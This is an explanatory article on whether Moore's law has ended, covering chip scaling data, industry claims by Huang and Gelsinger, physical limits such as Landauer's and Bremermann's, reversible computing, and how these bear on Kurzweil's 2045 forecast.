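# "Moore's law is dead": physical limits to computation and Kurzweil's exponential forecasts

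## What does "Moore's law is dead" mean, and who says so?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described an early form of the trend in 1965, and the industry kept to some version of it for the next half-century. Engineers and executives have since announced its end many times. Its end would matter outside the chip industry because the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects computing power to keep growing exponentially until, by 2045, people merge with machines vastly more intelligent than they are. Critics reply that the size of atoms is already limiting this growth. The science writer Adam Becker makes that case in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025).

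### Three laws under one name

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current flows, and the two states stand for 1 and 0. A handful of transistors wired together can add two digits or store one, and a processor consists of billions of them.

Manufacturers make transistors by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer while gases deposit or etch away material. In his early 2017 essay *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares this to printing, because a circuit takes about as long to print however many components it holds. Smaller transistors were therefore cheaper, since more of them fitted on each wafer. They also switched faster, because less charge had to move, and they worked just as well, because a switch only has to be distinguishably on or off. Since transistors lie flat on the wafer,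 manufacturers only had to shrink each side to 71% of its former length to fit twice as many into the same area.

Brooks counts four real data points on Moore's famous graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components per chip in the years 1962 to 1965. From these, Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extrapolated a doubling every year, to 65,000 components by 1975. His graph showed the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, rather than the most that could fit. Putting too few components on a chip wastes silicon and packaging, while putting too many on it makes too many chips faulty. Falling cost was part of the idea from the start, as Moore expected the cheapest point to rise from about 50 components in 1965 to about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

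Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the trend down into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown roughly 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. He considered the limits set by atoms still a long way off, and they played no part in this first forecast of a slowdown.

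The Caltech engineer Carver Mead named the trend, and the Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies planned their products around the schedule and then worked to meet it. There are also versions of the law other than Moore's own. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In a popular version, computer performance, rather than the number of transistors, doubles every eighteen months. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* connects that version with the Intel executive David House.

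These three trends (transistors per chip, cost per transistor, speed) moved together for so long that few people needed to distinguish them, but they have since diverged. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at Berkeley and a member of Intel's board, told Becker that Moore's law has stopped if it is about cost, because the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations, but that it continues if it is about the number of transistors on the most advanced systems.

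### Speed went first

Speed depended on a companion rule, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Under Dennard scaling, a transistor's power use shrinks in proportion to its area, so the power per unit of chip area stays constant. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed per volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of switchings per second. If every length shrinks to 0.7 of what it was and the voltage is lowered to match, capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to about 0.5, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the chip runs 40% faster and no hotter. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

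The rule failed in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Below a certain voltage, a transistor leaks current even when it is off. If the voltage stays fixed, each new transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, which doubles the heat per unit of area. Designers therefore stopped pushing the clock speed. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. In September 2022, Intel presented a 5.8-gigahertz chip as the world's fastest desktop processor, according to the company's live blog of the launch (Schultz, 2022). Doubling every eighteen months over those eighteen years would have multiplied the clock speed by about 4,000.

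Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but used them to put several processors on one chip. Brooks points out that this preserves the total number of operations per second but doesn't make a simple program run faster, because programmers can't simply split one program across many processors.

### Huang's remark and Intel's reply

The best-known declaration that Moore's law is dead came in September 2022 from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the graphics chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia had just announced its RTX 40-series graphics cards at $899 to $1,599, and Gordon Ung of PC World asked Huang what he would say to customers complaining about the prices. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO proclaims 'Moore's law is dead' over RTX 40-series GPU pricing* reports his answer most fully. Huang said Moore's law was dead because its ability to deliver "twice the performance at the same cost" every year and a half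 was "completely over". He said that silicon wafers had become far more expensive, and that chips that get cheaper over time were "a story of the past".

Huang's claim is about cost. He did not say that transistors had stopped shrinking, let alone that computers had stopped improving. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead* (2022) reports another answer from the same launch, in which he said that moving to a newer manufacturing process brought a gain of about 15% but raised the cost by more than that. He then said that the gain from Nvidia's chip designs, and from a neural network that fills in most of the picture, more than made up for this.

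Some of Nvidia's claims that week are hard to reconcile with the slogan. The company said that its $1,599 card ran *Microsoft Flight Simulator* at two to four times the speed of its predecessor, and Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO* puts the price rise since 2020 at 7%. If Nvidia's claim is accurate, performance at least doubled in two years at nearly the same price. The cheaper cards were a worse bargain, with the $899 model costing 29% more than the card it replaced.

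Huang also had a commercial interest in declaring Moore's law dead. Digital Trends' *Nvidia says falling GPU prices are 'a story of the past'* points out that Nvidia and its partners had too many older cards in stock, and that high prices for the new ones might push buyers towards the old. In the longer term, Nvidia benefits if progress comes from chip design, because it earns its money from design and pays other companies to manufacture its chips. Huang could still be right about wafer prices, but as a chief executive defending a price rise, he is not an ideal source.

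Intel, which manufactures its own chips and was seeking outside customers for its factories, had the opposite interest. On 27 September, days after Huang's remark, its chief executive Pat Gelsinger told a developers' conference that Moore's law was "alive and well". TechPowerUp's *Moore's Law Alive and Well, We Will Exhaust the Periodic Table* (2022) presents the two statements together. HotHardware's *Intel CEO Vows To Keep Moore's Law Going* reports Gelsinger's stronger prediction, made a year earlier, that Intel would match or beat the law's pace for the next decade.

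Gelsinger had softened his position by 2023. *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a talk at MIT in which he said that the golden era was over and that doubling now took closer to three years. He still expected a trillion transistors in a single package by 2030, up from about 100 billion at the time. That tenfold rise in seven years is one doubling every 2.1 years, which is very nearly the old pace. The two figures are consistent if, as Tom's Hardware suggests, the three years referred only to the manufacturing process and stacked chips made up the difference. He also conceded that the cost of a modern factory had risen from about $10 billion to about $20 billion in seven or eight years. That is hard to reconcile with "minimal rise in cost", and it puts his position much closer to Huang's than their slogans suggest.

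### Earlier death notices

In 2017, and again in 2022, Huang said that Moore's law was dead. Patterson (2017), in *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead*, called him the first head of a major semiconductor company to say so. Huang said it again in Berlin in October 2026, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, in *英伟达黄仁勋* (2026), and concluded that gains must now come from whole systems, software and algorithms.

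A few months before Huang's 2017 remark, Brooks gave a physical reason for the end of Moore's law. Features 5 nanometres across are only about 20 silicon atoms wide, he wrote, and much below that size quantum effects take over. Manufacturers have since sold chips labelled "3 nm" and "2 nm", but this doesn't refute him, because those labels are trade names for chipmaking generations, or process nodes, and no longer give the size of any part of the transistor.

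Moore himself wavered on whether the trend would last. In 1995 he said it was not about to stop. In 2003 he said that "No exponential change continues forever". In a later interview, which Becker quotes, he gave the industry another 10 to 20 years before transistors approached the size of atoms. Becker dates the interview to 2010, though the trade site Techworld appears to have published it in April 2005. That point would fall between 2015 and 2025 if the interview dates from 2005, or between 2020 and 2030 if it dates from 2010.

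### Exponentials and S-curves

Something grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Growth that meets a ceiling usually follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens near the ceiling. All three quantities in the table start at 1 and at first double with each step.

| Steps | Pure exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
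|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five steps, nobody could tell the columns apart by looking at the data. A long run of doublings is therefore poor evidence either that the doubling will continue or that it is about to stop. Knowing where the limit is requires knowing what causes it.

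### Kurzweil's law and Becker's argument

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns states that technology improves exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Better computers, for instance, help engineers design better computers. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one instance of a pattern that runs back through the history of technology to the evolution of life. He uses the law of accelerating returns to predict that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that the Singularity will come by 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

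Becker does not set out his reply as a formal argument, but its main line runs in four steps.

1. Every exponential trend ends, either by flattening into an S-curve or by stopping dead. Becker turns one of Kurzweil's own illustrations against him: lily pads that keep doubling soon cover the pond, and then they have nowhere left to grow. For computing, the force of this depends on the size of the pond, and so on how far today's machines are from the limits set by physics.

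2. Silicon has reached its limit. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, and Becker puts the smallest transistors yet made at around 0.3. Stacking transistors in layers buys some time, but chips cannot grow exponentially taller. Chip data test this step, by showing whether transistors have in fact stopped shrinking and getting cheaper.

3. No successor is ready. The carbon nanotubes on which Kurzweil pinned his hopes in 2005 have not worked out, and quantum computers promise large gains only on a few specialised tasks. Kurzweil grants that silicon will run out and expects a new technology to take over, as transistors once took over from vacuum tubes. The test here is whether computing power can keep growing exponentially without Moore's law.

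4. So computing power will not grow as the forecast requires, and the Singularity will not arrive on schedule. Becker adds a fallback: even if computers did keep getting faster, intelligence need not grow in step with them. How much of the forecast falls with Moore's law depends on what the first three steps establish, and on whether the forecast needs ever-faster hardware at all.

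## Have transistors stopped shrinking and getting cheaper?

The transistor gates on the most advanced chips now in production are 48 nanometres apart. Becker argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that silicon transistors "aren't going to get appreciably smaller, ever", because the smallest yet made are 0.3 nanometres, close to the 0.2-nanometre size of a silicon atom. His conclusion would follow if ordinary chips contained transistors that small, but they don't.

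### The 0.3-nanometre transistor

Becker's figure matches a laboratory device that Tian-Ling Ren's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published in *Nature* in March 2022. IEEE Spectrum's *These Transistor Gates Are Just One Carbon Atom Thick* compares its shape to two steps of a staircase. Current runs from a metal contact on the upper step to another on the lower one, through a single layer of molybdenum disulfide that covers the steps. The upper step contains a flat sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, and only the sheet's edge comes close to the molybdenum disulfide. That edge serves as the gate, so the gate's length equals the thickness of graphene, 0.34 nanometres.

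The figure is a gate length, the distance over which the gate controls the current. It excludes the contacts, the insulation and the step itself, which would also take up room on a chip. It also applies only while the transistor is on. Semiconductor Engineering's *Vertical MoS2 transistors with sub-1-nm gate lengths* (2022) quotes the group's simulations, which give an effective length of 4.54 nanometres when the transistor is off. Ren's group had not yet built a processor from such devices, and named a one-bit processor as its next goal.

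The current in this device does not pass through silicon. In silicon, according to IEEE Spectrum, a gate shorter than about 5 nanometres cannot control the current. That is about 25 atoms, so gates in silicon transistors have to stop shrinking long before they reach Becker's limit of one atom.

### What a "2 nm" chip measures

Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) lists the real dimensions behind the "2 nm" label on today's most advanced chips. Imec is a Belgian research institute whose roadmap sets out what the chip industry expects to build.

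Logic circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers place side by side. A cell's width depends mostly on the spacing of the gates, and its height is the number of wiring tracks that cross it times the spacing of the wires. The table compares today's cells with those of the "0.3 nm" generation, which TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) places in 2038. The last row multiplies gate spacing by cell height.

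| | "2 nm" (2026) | "0.3 nm" (2038) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate spacing | 48 nm | 39 nm |
| Wire spacing | 22 nm | 12–16 nm |
| Wiring tracks per cell | 6 | 3 |
| Cell height | 132 nm | about 50 nm |
| Cell area per gate | 6,336 nm² | about 1,950 nm² |

A gate, a contact and the insulation between them must all fit within the 48 nanometres. Each gate on these chips is therefore shorter than 48 nanometres, but it must be longer than about 5 nanometres to switch off. Even in 2038, on chips with "0.3 nm" in their name, neighbouring gates would be nearly 200 silicon atoms apart.

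The labels also exaggerate progress from one generation to the next. If "7 nm" and "2 nm" were real lengths, the newer process would fit 12 times as many transistors into the same area. The wires on a "7 nm" chip are 40 nanometres apart, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. Shrinking that spacing to 22 nanometres in both directions would fit only 3.3 times as many transistors.

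Becker's conclusion is better supported than his argument for it. Gate spacing is projected to fall by only 19% in the twelve years to 2038, whereas lengths on a chip used to shrink by 29% in a single generation. TrendForce reports that imec expects gate spacing to reach fundamental limits after about 2030. Silicon transistors placed side by side will not get much closer together, even though they are still far larger than an atom.

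Cells can still shrink in the other direction. The plan is for a cell to take up less than a third of its present area by 2038, mostly by halving the number of wiring tracks. One way to free up tracks is to deliver power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Moore would have counted this as "device and circuit cleverness". Overall, density would rise 3.2-fold in twelve years, or double about every seven years. Even that may be optimistic, since an earlier version of imec's roadmap scheduled the "0.2 nm" generation for 2036 and the current one puts it around 2041.

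### Why gates stop shrinking so early

A transistor's gate switches it off by raising an energy barrier that electrons in the channel lack the energy to cross. Each electron still has a small chance of appearing on the far side, a quantum effect called tunnelling. The chance is roughly e^(−2κd), where d is the thickness of the barrier and κ depends on its height. Halving the thickness changes this chance to its square root, so one in a trillion becomes one in a million. Tunnelling is negligible in a long gate, but shortening the gate thins the barrier, and a very short gate lets through too much current for the transistor to switch off properly.

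Other electrons leak over the barrier because they have enough heat energy. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts to cut this current tenfold. The best of the Tsinghua devices needed 117 millivolts. At that rate, cutting the current 100,000-fold takes almost 0.6 volts, compared with 0.3 for an ideal switch. Short gates tend to need larger voltage changes because the voltage on the far contact also lowers the barrier, which weakens the gate's control.

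Chipmakers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In the FinFET, which Liu co-invented, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In the nanosheet transistors now entering production, the gate surrounds the channel.

Small transistors also differ more from one another. If a gate is 25 atoms long, one atom more or less changes its length by 4%, and billions of transistors on a chip have to work at the same voltage. Atomically thin materials such as molybdenum disulfide would allow shorter gates, but they are far from ready. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, June 2026) reported that imec and two industry partners had made such transistors on a full-size production wafer, with gates 28 nanometres long, and that 94% of them worked. If failures are independent, about one in 500 circuits of 100 such transistors would work. According to *Chips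 in the Flatland* (2026), the processors researchers have built from these materials so far have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004, which went on sale in 1971.

### Are chips still gaining transistors?

The number of transistors on a chip can keep rising even if transistors stop shrinking. In *What's next for computing?*, the computing researcher Jonathan Koomey (2026) plots the average transistor count of each year's CPUs (general-purpose processors) from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years. The counts have fallen below the line, and he concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data come from a database that he and colleagues at MIT had spent two years assembling. MIT made it public, with graphics processors (GPUs) included, on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

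*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, finds weaker evidence of a slowdown. Among the chips in Wikipedia's table, transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years between 1970 and 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier part of the period and 2.44 in the later part, but chips vary so widely that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Wikipedia's table is not a systematic sample, so I would give Koomey's database more weight.

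The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If the count doubles every 2.12 years instead of every two, after fifty years it is too low by a factor of 2.7, so chips could end up well below Koomey's line without any recent slowdown. An average can also fall behind when manufacturers sell more small chips, even as the largest keep growing. When Liu told Becker that the count still doubles roughly every two years, she was talking about "the most advanced integrated system", and she went on to discuss the transistors in a whole package, which may contain several chips.

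That wording matters for GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chips had grown almost to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one piece. With its 2024 generation, Nvidia began joining two chips and selling them as one GPU. This doubles the transistors per GPU without shrinking them, but it takes twice as much silicon. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 to the growth that Moore analysed in 1975, but a single chip now has little room to grow.

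The bigger devices cost more and use more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that from 2007 to 2025, the launch price of each year's fastest Nvidia datacentre GPU rose by 22.7% a year and its power consumption by 8.6% a year. Computing performance rose much faster than either.

### Stacking

The industry's main plan for fitting more transistors into a given area is to stack them. Digital circuits pair two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Today the two sit side by side with a gap between them. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* explains that when one is placed on top of the other, the gap no longer takes up area on the chip. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments with this design shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, and that imec expects chips to use it from the early 2030s.

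IBM presented a prototype chip with two layers of transistors in June 2026. It is about the size of a fingernail and holds almost 100 billion transistors, according to Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*. IBM labels the process "0.7 nm" and hopes to start production within five years. The chip is nearly twice as dense as the "2 nm" prototype that IBM showed in 2021, but doubling every two years would have made it 5.7 times as dense. Since the new chip has two layers, this gain suggests that each layer is no denser than the 2021 chip.

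Becker objects to stacking because chips cannot grow exponentially taller. His objection applies once the volume of a transistor can hardly shrink any further. Liu agrees that the number of transistors per unit of volume will not grow exponentially. If chips have two layers in 2032 and all further growth comes from stacking, doubling the number of transistors every two years would require 64 layers by 2042 and 2,048 by 2052. Every layer produces heat, which has to escape through the same surface, and IBM's engineers were still working on thermal noise with two layers.

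The argument is sound, but it doesn't imply a date. On imec's roadmap, cells shrink by roughly another factor of three, partly through this first step of stacking. Each later doubling of the number of layers would extend the trend by two years if engineers could cool the chips.

### Cost

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process fits 50% more working transistors onto a wafer that costs 50% more, shrinking them doesn't lower the cost of each one.

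Liu's remark to Becker about rising costs suggests that the saving has gone. She gave no figures, and chipmakers don't normally publish what they charge for a wafer, so outsiders can't check her statement precisely. But as a member of Intel's board, she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Huang made the same complaint about wafer prices in 2022, as a customer.

A rough calculation suggests that transistors will not get much cheaper soon. On imec's roadmap, transistor density grows by about 10% a year until 2038, so transistors get cheaper only if the cost of a wafer rises more slowly than that. Gelsinger's figures imply that the cost of a modern factory also rises by about 10% a year. Factories are only part of the cost of a wafer, and a newer factory may produce more wafers. Still, if wafer costs follow factory costs, the price of a transistor will stay roughly the same.

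Stacking transistors does little to make them cheaper. IBM makes its two-layer chip by bonding two wafers together, so doubling the number of transistors requires processing about twice as much silicon.

### Eighteen times the effort

Becker's last piece of evidence is about how much research each doubling takes. It comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of the transistor count by the number of researchers needed to achieve that growth. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

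Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily about every two years, rising about two-million-fold. The research effort needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Becker concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns, the opposite of what Kurzweil claims.

Whether that is right depends on how returns are measured. Counted in transistors, output rose two-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. Returns diminished only in the sense that the same number of researchers produced a smaller percentage gain each year. But a forecast of steady doubling depends on that percentage gain, and to keep it constant the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years. It can go on doing so while its revenue grows at that pace, but its revenue can't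 grow faster than the whole economy forever.

The result also bears on the mechanism behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Engineers in 2014 had far better computers than those in 1971, yet the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace. The better computers did not make up for the growing difficulty of the problems. Liu made the same objection when she told Becker that Kurzweil's law was "a little too simplistic" because it ignores that the complexity of the technology also grows exponentially.

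## How far are today's computers from the limits set by physics?

Silicon transistors will soon stop shrinking, but that limits only one kind of switch, while other physical limits apply to every possible computer. Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit. Bremermann's limit is the most bits per second that a kilogram of matter can process. Today's chips are much closer to the heat limit than to the speed limit.

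### Landauer's limit

A particle in a box can serve as a bit that is 0 when the particle is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the left half without knowing where it started.

1. Before the erasure the particle could be in either half, and afterwards it can only be in the left. Two possible states have become one.
2. A system's entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving W lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2.
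3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q is at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing a bit produces heat however the computer is designed. The basic laws of motion never take two different starting states to the same final state, so the difference between a 0 and a 1 has to remain somewhere. If it isn't stored in another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

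John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that only operations that lose information must do so. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced the result (Bennett and Landauer, 1985, *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*). If all four possible pairs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average.

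### Testing the limit

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit in 2012 with a silica bead two micrometres across. A laser trap held the bead in one of two neighbouring positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they changed the trap so that the bead ended up in the same position wherever it had started. Slower erasure produced less heat, but the average never settled below kT ln 2.

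A much smaller device came close to the limit in October 2026. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit stored in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconducting niobium film. At 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C), the vortex could rest in either of two spots a few nanometres apart. The team pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and measured the energy lost in each cycle from how far its motion lagged behind the force.

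The steady back-and-forth motion was not a true erasure, which starts from an unknown position, so the team simulated one. They found that it would dissipate about five times Landauer's limit at 150,000 operations per second, and they expect about ten times the limit at 250 million per second. When they drove the vortex slowly, the energy lost per cycle fell below the limit. This does not violate the limit, because at such speeds heat made the vortex hop between the two spots by itself, so it could not have stored a bit.

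The cold makes the result look better than it is. At 4.2 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 1/71 of its room-temperature value. But the heat has to be pumped out into a warm room, and even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work for each joule it removes. Including that work, the bit uses five times the room-temperature limit, so the cooling gains nothing. With a refrigerator a quarter as efficient as a perfect one, the bit uses about 20 times that limit.

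Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, warns that refrigeration considerably shrinks the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A rough calculation supports this. A transistor on a "5 nm" chip uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, according to Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. The vortex bit uses about 500,000 times less energy not counting refrigeration, but only about 1,800 times less with the quarter-efficient refrigerator included. That would still be a large gain, though the calculation leaves out the energy used by the circuits that read and control the bit.

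### The speed limit

In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast a given mass can process information. In quantum physics, a process that repeats ν times per second has an energy of hν, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A mass m has a total energy of mc², so nothing in it can repeat more than mc²/h times per second. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second.

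Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later gave the idea a more rigorous basis. They proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from its starting state. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. With E = mc², this gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower.

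Lloyd calls a one-kilogram, one-litre computer running at this speed the "ultimate laptop". It would have to turn all of its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to radiate away its errors. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

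He also estimates how fast a computer made of ordinary matter could run. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10^15 times per second, the computer would perform about 10^40 operations per second without exploding. Reading even 10^23 bits from such a memory would take thousands of years at 10^12 bits per second.

### How many doublings are left?

MIT Technology Review published estimates in October 2026 of how far today's chips are from the physical limits on energy use and speed. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the chips use less than six orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's minimum, and their speed is about 35 orders of magnitude below its theoretical limit. The table converts these and other estimates into doublings, and into years at the traditional pace of one doubling every two years.

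| Comparison | Factor | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: chips today and the best possible with current technology | 200 | 8 | 15 |
| Energy: one transistor operation and one erased bit | 35,000 | 15 | 30 |
| Energy: MIT Technology Review's estimate | under 10^6 | under 20 | under 40 |
| Energy: one arithmetic operation and ten erased bits | 3 × 10^6 | 21–22 | 43 |
| Speed: today and Lloyd's ordinary matter | 2 × 10^24 | 81 | 161 |
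| Speed: today and Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 10^35 | 116 | 232 |

The energy estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. The figure of 35,000 comes from dividing Reilly and Lloyd's 10^-16 joules by Landauer's limit, so it applies to a single transistor. A chip needs many transistors for one multiplication, and it also uses energy to move the numbers around.

The figure of three million includes those overheads. It comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note published by the research organisation Forethought and written by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025). They put the best chips at about 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, so one operation uses as much energy as a thousand of Reilly and Lloyd's transistor operations. They estimate that an efficient chip would have to erase about ten bits per operation. Each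 operation turns two eight-bit numbers into one, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more.

The factor of 200, which Davidson and colleagues cite, is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how far chips can improve within the current technology. That ceiling is much lower than the one set by Landauer's limit. Moving a single electron through the 0.3 volts that even an ideal transistor needs to switch off takes 17 times as much energy as Landauer's limit, and a real chip has to move many electrons along its wires. At one doubling every two years, the current technology would reach its ceiling by about 2040.

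The larger speed figures are of little use for judging any forecast for this century, because most of the gap comes from counting the energy in the computer's mass, which no known machine could use for computing. In 2000, Lloyd estimated the gap at 40 orders of magnitude and calculated that it would close in 250 years if Moore's law continued. He called such an extrapolation highly unlikely to hold.

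### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erases nothing can use less energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a computer could carry out any computation.

Reversible computing needs gates that lose no information. The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first input, the control, passes through unchanged. If the control is 0, the other two inputs also pass through unchanged, and if it is 1, they swap places. Sending the outputs through a second Fredkin gate restores the original inputs. The gate can still do ordinary logic. With A as the control and B and 0 as the other two inputs, the third output is A AND B.

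The other two outputs are left over, and a long computation produces many such bits. Erasing them would use up all the energy that the gates had saved. Bennett solved this by copying the answer and then running the whole computation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value. Works in Progress gives the example of 3 + 5 = 8. An ordinary computer discards the 3 and the 5, while Bennett's keeps enough information to recover them from the 8.

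Saving this energy requires computing more slowly. In one of Bennett and Landauer's models, balls move through pipes filled with a thick fluid, and the friction is proportional to their speed. Moving them at half the speed halves the energy per operation, so there is no minimum energy if the computation can run arbitrarily slowly. But if each gate runs 100 times more slowly to save 99% of the energy, doing the same work in the same time takes 100 times as many gates. Running the computation backwards also roughly doubles the number of steps, and storing the leftover bits takes memory. Reversible computers would therefore be most useful if transistors became very cheap, but transistor prices are no longer falling much.

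Correcting errors also takes a minimum amount of energy, because it means erasing the record of what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd show that this minimum grows with the length of the computation, but it can still be small. With one random error per million operations, correction has to erase at least 0.00002 bits per operation, which takes about a 50,000th of the energy Landauer's limit sets for erasing one bit.

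In nature, the enzyme RNA polymerase works roughly like this. It copies DNA into RNA one unit at a time, and random molecular motion sometimes makes it step back. Bennett and Landauer report that when biologists adjust the surrounding chemicals to slow it down, it wastes less energy per unit copied.

Engineers are not nearly as far along. Lloyd (2000) cited reversible electronic circuits that wasted considerably less energy than conventional ones. Experimenters have since built superconducting registers that pass bits around a loop and use less energy per step than Landauer's limit, at speeds up to about 1.4 billion steps per second. A version that included components designed for reversible logic used about 16 times the limit. These registers only move bits, which is much easier than computing with them. The engineer Michael Frank has worked for years to make reversible computing practical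 (Quanta Magazine, 2025), but he has cautioned that it remains subject to some basic limits (Frank, 2002). The Margolus–Levitin bound is one of them, because a reversible gate also has to change state.

### Kurzweil's computer of 2045

Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he discusses Lloyd's laptop and argues that the limit is too high to matter for his forecast. He is right about speed. He predicts that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 5 × 10^24 times as many.

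Heat is a much more serious problem. If each calculation erases one bit, 10^26 calculations per second need at least 10^26 × 2.9 × 10^-21 watts, or about 290 kilowatts. That is about a hundred times what a household socket can supply. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the computer would use $1,000 worth of electricity in about 35 hours. With Forethought's ten erasures per operation, it would use that much in about three and a half hours.

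Kurzweil assumes that by the Singularity the world will be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion of these computers. Together they would need at least 290 terawatts, roughly 15 times as much power as humanity now uses in all forms.

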